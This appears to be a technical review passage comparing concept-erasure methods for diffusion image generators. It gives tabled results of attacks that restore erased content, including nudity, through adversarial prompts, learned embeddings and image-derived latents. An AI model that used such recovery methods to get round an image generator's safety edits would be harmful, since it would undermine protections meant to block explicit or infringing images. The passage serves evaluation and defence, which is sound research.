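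Testing with another classifier can expose a model that has learned to fool the classifier used in training. In object experiments, Komaei Koma and colleagues selected noise with InceptionV3 and tested the results with ResNet-50, which has a different architecture. After ESD, ResNet-50 found the target in only 1.2% of pictures without adaptive sampling, which left little room for improvement, and in 1.0% with it. Adaptive sampling had a larger effect on non-target classes after erasure with Receler, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 79.9%. Even classifiers with different architectures can make the same mistakes if they learned from similar pictures. SafeDiffusion-R1 could have the same problem because its HPSv2 reward and Q16 test are both related to CLIP.

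Komaei Koma and colleagues also replaced InceptionV3 with EfficientNet and MobileNetV2. Their results for these two classifiers look too regular to be strong evidence. In 39 of 40 comparisons, the accuracy on retained classes is exactly 2.0 points lower with MobileNetV2. The style results are similarly regular. Adding adaptive sampling to ESD raises accuracy on the other styles by 2.51 points for nine of the ten erased styles and by 2.55 for the tenth, Van Gogh. Measurements on thousands of generated pictures would normally vary more.

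### Disagreement between detectors

The nudity experiments lack this regularity, and they include human judgements. The next table converts the paper's counts to percentages of pictures that contain nudity. The two detectors scored 4,000 pictures per model, and five annotators labelled 2,000 per model, generated from half as many prompts.

| Model | NudeNet (%) | Open-NSFW2 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
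| Unedited | 67.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| UCE | 17.2 | 33.5 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial preservation | 9.9 | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| With adaptive sampling | 6.9 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 17.3 | 33.0 |
| With adaptive sampling | 2.6 | 8.2 | 21.8 |
| ESD | 5.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 |
| With adaptive sampling | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The four original methods rank in the same order in the human and automatic results, but the rates of detected nudity differ widely, although Komaei Koma and colleagues write that the two sets of results closely match. People found nudity in 24% of ESD's pictures, more than four times NudeNet's figure, so a developer who relied on NudeNet would consider this model nearly safe.

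The ESD results suggest that adaptive sampling did more than train the model to evade NudeNet. If that were its only effect, NudeNet's figures should have fallen much more than the others, but they fell by 56%, compared with 61% for Open-NSFW2 and 89% for human raters. For Receler, the reductions were 59%, 53% and 34%, respectively. Some of Receler's improvement may therefore appear only in the detectors' scores, although the different sets of pictures could also explain part of the gap.

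Kil and colleagues compared NudeNet and Q16 with a vision-language model and found that the two classifiers often label the meaningless noise of a failed generation as safe. The vision-language model sorts pictures into four groups: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. The last group includes pictures that have lost the subject of the prompt, such as one with no recognisable person when the prompt asked for a nude person.

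The extra group changes the assessment of RECE, an iterative extension of UCE. On 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, RECE produced no full violations, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only those. But 45.6% of its pictures were irrelevant, compared with 3.8% for the unedited model. For ESD, 13.9% of pictures were full violations and 7.6% were irrelevant. Kil and colleagues count partial violations as safe, which gives overall safety rates of 54.4% for RECE and 78.5% for ESD.

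Twenty people checked the vision-language model's labels. They agreed with it on 93.0% of the pictures in the sexual category, but only on 78.6% for hate and 70.0% for harassment. For hate and harassment, differences of a few points between methods may come from errors in the model's labels.

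## Tests with adversarial images, 2025 and 2026

The noise prediction $\epsilon_{W+\Delta}(z_t,c,t)$ depends on the noisy latent $z_t$ as well as the prompt $c$, and image-editing tools let users supply the starting picture. Most erasure losses train the prediction for chosen prompts, on latents that seldom contain the target. ESD samples its latents from the edited model, which produces fewer Van Goghs as training goes on, and Concept Ablation adds noise to ordinary paintings. Neither loss does much to constrain the prediction when the latent already contains Van Gogh's brushwork and the prompt is empty.

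With an empty prompt, guidance has no effect, and the sampler uses only the unconditional prediction. All but One penalizes changes to that prediction. If the penalty worked perfectly, the edited model would use an empty prompt to finish a half-denoised Van Gogh exactly as the original model does.

It also matters how far denoising has got. If an edit changes the noise prediction by $\delta$, the estimate of the clean latent moves by

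$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\delta .$$

In the two-dimensional example, ESD moves the noise prediction by 1.2 units. This shifts the clean estimate by 3.6 units when $\bar\alpha_t=0.1$ but only 0.4 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. So even an edit that works has less influence the more finished the starting image is.

### Avoiding a concept and removing it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possible effects of an edit. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the target when the prompt asks for it, but the model can still draw the target. Destruction-based removal makes images of the target unlikely under any input. In ESD's notation, avoidance changes $P(x\mid c)$ for the prompt "Van Gogh", while removal lowers $P(x)$ for every image $x$ in Van Gogh's style. ESD's formula describes removal, but its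 training enforces the formula for one prompt, so avoidance is more likely.

Ordinary outputs can't show whether an edited model has lost a concept or still has it but no longer generates it when prompted. If the prompt "Van Gogh" produces a photograph, either could be true, since even an unedited model produces a coherent image from a random string of letters.

Lu and colleagues expected a model that had lost a concept to consistently replace it with a close neighbour, and a model that was avoiding the concept to produce varied images. Two methods that they class as destructive did tend to produce one alternative, and ESD's replacements varied more. The researchers admit that consistency is not always a reliable sign, because a loss with an anchor gives a consistent replacement by design, whatever has happened to the target concept.

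### Seven methods compared

The main experiments used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gradient ascent trains on 500 pictures of the target and raises the ordinary squared error instead of lowering it. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the target better, then moves the original weights 1.75 times as far in the opposite direction. The other five methods were UCE, its extension RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u and STEREO.

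Besides ordinary prompts and learned embeddings, the study used two tests with pictures. In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps that generate a picture of the target, and the edited model runs the rest. In the inpainting test, the edited model fills a blank square in the middle of a picture of the target. The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target or, in the last column, an unrelated concept that the model should still draw.

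| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
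| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

The methods perform similarly on ordinary prompts but differ when the original model runs the first ten steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The erased concept then appears 62% of the time with UCE and 3% with gradient ascent. STEREO resists learned embeddings, which resemble the attacks used in its training, but its rate of producing the erased concept rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model runs five more steps. The three most resistant methods also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, which their models drew recognisably in 52% to 60% of pictures, compared with 70% to 75% for the other methods.

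For the CLIP scores, lower is better except in the last column.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 30.2 | 30.2 | 29.5 | – |
| UCE | 22.4 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 29.6 | 26.9 | 31.2 |
| RECE | 21.2 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 30.5 |
| ESD-x | 21.1 | 30.6 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 26.8 | 30.8 |
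| ESD-u | 20.9 | 28.0 | 26.9 | 27.5 | 23.9 | 30.7 |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 27.8 | 22.7 | 29.0 |
| Task Vector | 23.1 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 28.8 |

For inpainting, CLIP is the better guide. The blank square covers about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier looked at the whole picture, so most of what it judged was the untouched original. The CLIP scores cover only the square. By that measure STEREO and ESD-u did best, and Task Vector did little better than RECE even though learned embeddings rarely worked against it. One of its models still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. (RECE's two completion scores are identical to the second decimal in the paper, while its classifier results differ by nine points, so one of them may be a copying error.)

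Gradient ascent had the highest CLIP score of the seven on ordinary prompts, although the classifier almost never found the target. This would be consistent with the model drawing something closely related to the target instead.

These results roughly match what each loss covers. The UCE and RECE losses compare text projections and contain no latents, and these two models, along with ESD-x, were the least resistant to the completion test. Gradient ascent and Task Vector were the most resistant. They compute their error on noisy pictures of the target, which are close to the latents that the test supplies. ESD-u fell in between, but it has the same loss as ESD-x, so the loss can't be the whole explanation.

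### Image inputs with and without the target's name

*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) covers ten erasure methods and four targets. It reports that adversarial images combined with text recover erased concepts across many methods.

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the words accompanying an image matter. They erased ten everyday classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often an object detector still found the class. Receler, one of the three erasure methods they tested, trains against adversarial embeddings. In the last two rows below, the edited model starts from a latent that corresponds to a picture of the erased class, with an empty prompt. In the final row, the attacker has the original model but can't inspect the edited one.

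| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embeddings | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Image-derived latent | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Image-derived latent, original model only | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Receler's training protected it completely against adversarial prompts and partly against learned embeddings, but it did no better than the other two against image-derived latents. With those latents, all three scored close to the 96.1% that the unedited model scored on ordinary prompts, so the edits had practically no effect on this kind of input.

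Naming the target made recovery less likely. With an empty prompt, the recovery rate was above 92% for all three models, but with the target's name it could be closer to 50%. This difference would be expected if the models had learned to steer away from the word "airplane" but could still draw aeroplanes. If they had lost that ability, there would be no reason for the name to lower the recovery rate.

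Such a test gives only limited evidence that a model retains a concept, because an image-derived latent already holds most of the picture. A generator trained without any aeroplanes might still reproduce one from its latent. The objection is weaker for inpainting, where the surroundings supply brushwork to imitate, and for completion after ten steps. Testing a model trained without the concept would show how much of the recovery comes from the input. Even without that control, the result matters to a developer who wants to stop people from producing the pictures, whether or not the model retains the concept.

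Weng and colleagues also propose a defence that disrupts the relevant part of the latent during sampling. It cut the rates for image-derived latents to between 35% and 54%, but it has the same weakness as a filter.

### Robustness against preservation

Two comparisons from late 2026 reach rather different conclusions about whether a robust edit has to be a destructive one. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, concentrate on preserving close relatives of the target. Like UCE, their method edits the matrices that turn text into keys and values, but it stops once the target has moved far enough. With $M_0$ as the original matrix, $M$ as its replacement and sim as cosine similarity, the two main terms are

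$$\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{sim}(Mc,M_0c)-m_1\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\max\Big(0,\;m_2-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(Mc,M_0a)}{\mathrm{sim}(M_0c,M_0a)}\Big)$$

The first term pushes the target's representation away from its original position until the similarity between the two falls to $m_1$. The second term keeps the target from drifting too far from the anchor. With $m_2=0.4$, the target must keep at least 40% of its original similarity to the anchor. For 50 artist styles, the original similarity to the anchor "a painting in the style of an artist" averaged 0.65, so a typical style must stay above 0.26. Celebrities start further from their anchor, "person", at 0.48, so their threshold is only 0.19. A fixed threshold would have been too strict for some concepts and too loose for others.

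The robustness tests covered nudity. CMMD uses CLIP embeddings to measure the distance between two sets of images, here the edited model's and the unedited model's. A lower value means better preservation.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk success (%) | Learned-embedding success (%) | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92 | 69 | 13.94 |
| UCE | 92 | 79 | 4.05 |
| Push–Pull | 83 | 20 | 1.43 |
| DUO | 47 | 1 | 6.44 |
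| STEREO | 8 | 4 | 139.47 |

DUO, which trains on pairs of nude and clothed pictures, and STEREO are more robust but preserve less. Chatthee and colleagues say that both compromise preservation significantly, but STEREO does so far more. Its CMMD is over 20 times DUO's, which is less than half of ESD's. In their own plots, Push–Pull performs about as well as DUO on nudity and better on celebrities, styles and characters. DUO's 1% should also be interpreted with some caution because Park and colleagues reported corrupted pictures under this kind of attack.

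STEREO's 8% is the third figure for the same method, attack and base model, after 14.08% and 30.99%.

None of these attacks uses an image. Push–Pull changes only the weights that process text, and its loss also includes a term that keeps the empty-prompt prediction steady on pure noise. There is therefore little reason to expect it to resist an adversarial image.

Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase, which trains on pairs of pictures with and without the target, against TINA+, an attack that uses no text. The table gives the attack's success rate, and for nudity it gives the rate under each of the two detectors.

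| Method | Van Gogh (%) | Taylor Swift (%) | Nudity, combined detector (%) | Nudity, NudeNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76 | 100 | 42.4 | 100 |
| ESD | 60 | 96 | 39.0 | 86.4 |
| MACE | 72 | – | 43.2 | 93.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 68 | – | 44.9 | 92.4 |
| STEREO | 46 | 94 | 47.5 | 97.5 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 6 | 0 | 19.5 |

Most of these edits barely affected the text-free attack. STEREO completely blocked the six other attacks on Swift, but the text-free attack still succeeded in 94% of cases. VisualErase cut that to 6% (3 of 50 pictures), and its FID on everyday captions was 13.8, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.0. STEREO's heavy losses elsewhere therefore don't show that robustness always requires such large losses.

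The result of zero for nudity is less certain than it appears, because NudeNet flagged 23 of 118 cases and the combined detector is known to miss some nude pictures. The test also resembles the training, since VisualErase is trained to redirect noisy pictures of the target under an empty prompt and TINA+ tests the model without a prompt. Inpainting or completion would be a more independent check, but the paper's seven attacks included neither.

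### How much of the difference comes from the loss

The methods in these tables differ in much more than their losses. Lu and colleagues ran ESD for 200 steps, a fifth of the number used in the original ESD paper, and gradient ascent for at most 60. UCE edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer, while Task Vector changes the whole noise predictor. Chatthee and colleagues ran each earlier method with its recommended layers, steps and strength, which is a fair way to compare finished methods but can't isolate the effect of the loss.

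In these comparisons from the study by Lu and colleagues, the choice of layers mattered more than the choice of loss. ESD offers a partial control, because its two variants were trained with the same loss, number of steps and learning rate. Recovery with learned embeddings was 65.9% when only the cross-attention layers were trained (ESD-x) and 31.8% when all the other layers were trained instead. Recovery after ten steps of completion was 54.8% and 36.9%, respectively. UCE also changes cross-attention but uses quite a different loss, and its results on the same two tests differed from those of ESD-x by only five to seven percentage points.

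Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found the same pattern by intervening on the edited network's internal activations. Recovery was higher for ESD-x than for ESD-u for 11 of 13 concepts and equal for the other two. For cats, it was 74% with ESD-x and 10% with ESD-u. These figures are exploratory because the researchers report the better of two versions of their test for each case. A fresh run on cats erased with UCE succeeded 7 times in 48 (15%), compared with 76% in the main table. The researchers also warn that the intervention carries information from the original model, so recovering a cat doesn't prove that the edited model had kept the concept.

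The best evidence that the loss matters comes from VisualErase's ablation, which changed only the loss terms and kept the layers and other settings fixed. With the prompted term alone, the text-free attack recovered Van Gogh in 66% of cases. With the empty-prompt term alone, it succeeded in 2%, and with both terms, it never succeeded. The prompted term trains on noisy Van Goghs with realistic versions as the goal, yet it left the model about as exposed as ESD, against which the attack succeeded in 60% of cases. Defining the target with pictures instead of words evidently didn't help by itself, but applying the loss when there was no prompt did.

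The same paper then kept the full loss and varied the weights that training could change.

| Weights trained | Text-free attack (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 46 | 2 | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention | 2 | 0 | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 0 | 6 | 14.2 |
| All attention | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

Self-attention layers relate parts of the picture to each other and receive no text. With an empty prompt, the cross-attention keys and values are the same whatever the latent contains, so editing only the weights that produce them does little to make the model respond differently to Van Gogh's brushwork. This may be why the full loss failed there in 46% of cases, the same rate as STEREO.

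The two ablations suggest that a developer needs both a loss that covers the empty prompt and layers that can act on it. Both tested one style on one base model, with about 50 pictures per setting, so small gaps such as 0% against 2% are not meaningful, but 66% against 2% is far too large to be chance. The comparison with STEREO is harder to interpret because VisualErase made 1,000 updates to the weights and STEREO made 600, with a different training target. No experiment here varies only the anchor or only the number of steps under an image test, so the 46-point gap on Van Gogh can't be attributed to any single difference between the methods.

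### Losses missing from the image tests

None of these comparisons includes image-input results for losses based on a classifier score or a reward, such as those of TILDE and SafeDiffusion-R1. They also lack such results for losses that use a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, and for Minimalist Concept Erasure, which applies its loss to the final output.

DUO is the most interesting omission, since Chatthee and colleagues report only its success rates against prompts and embeddings, not adversarial images. DUO raises the model's error on noisy nude pictures and does not change the cross-attention layers. This is close to the combination that worked for VisualErase, so DUO should resist adversarial images better than ESD or UCE.

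The tests also cover almost no newer generators. The image tests by Lu, Weng and Xiang and their colleagues all used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Shi and colleagues tried their internal intervention on FLUX.1 [schnell] with one dog breed and one erasure method. They recovered the breed in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for a random intervention.
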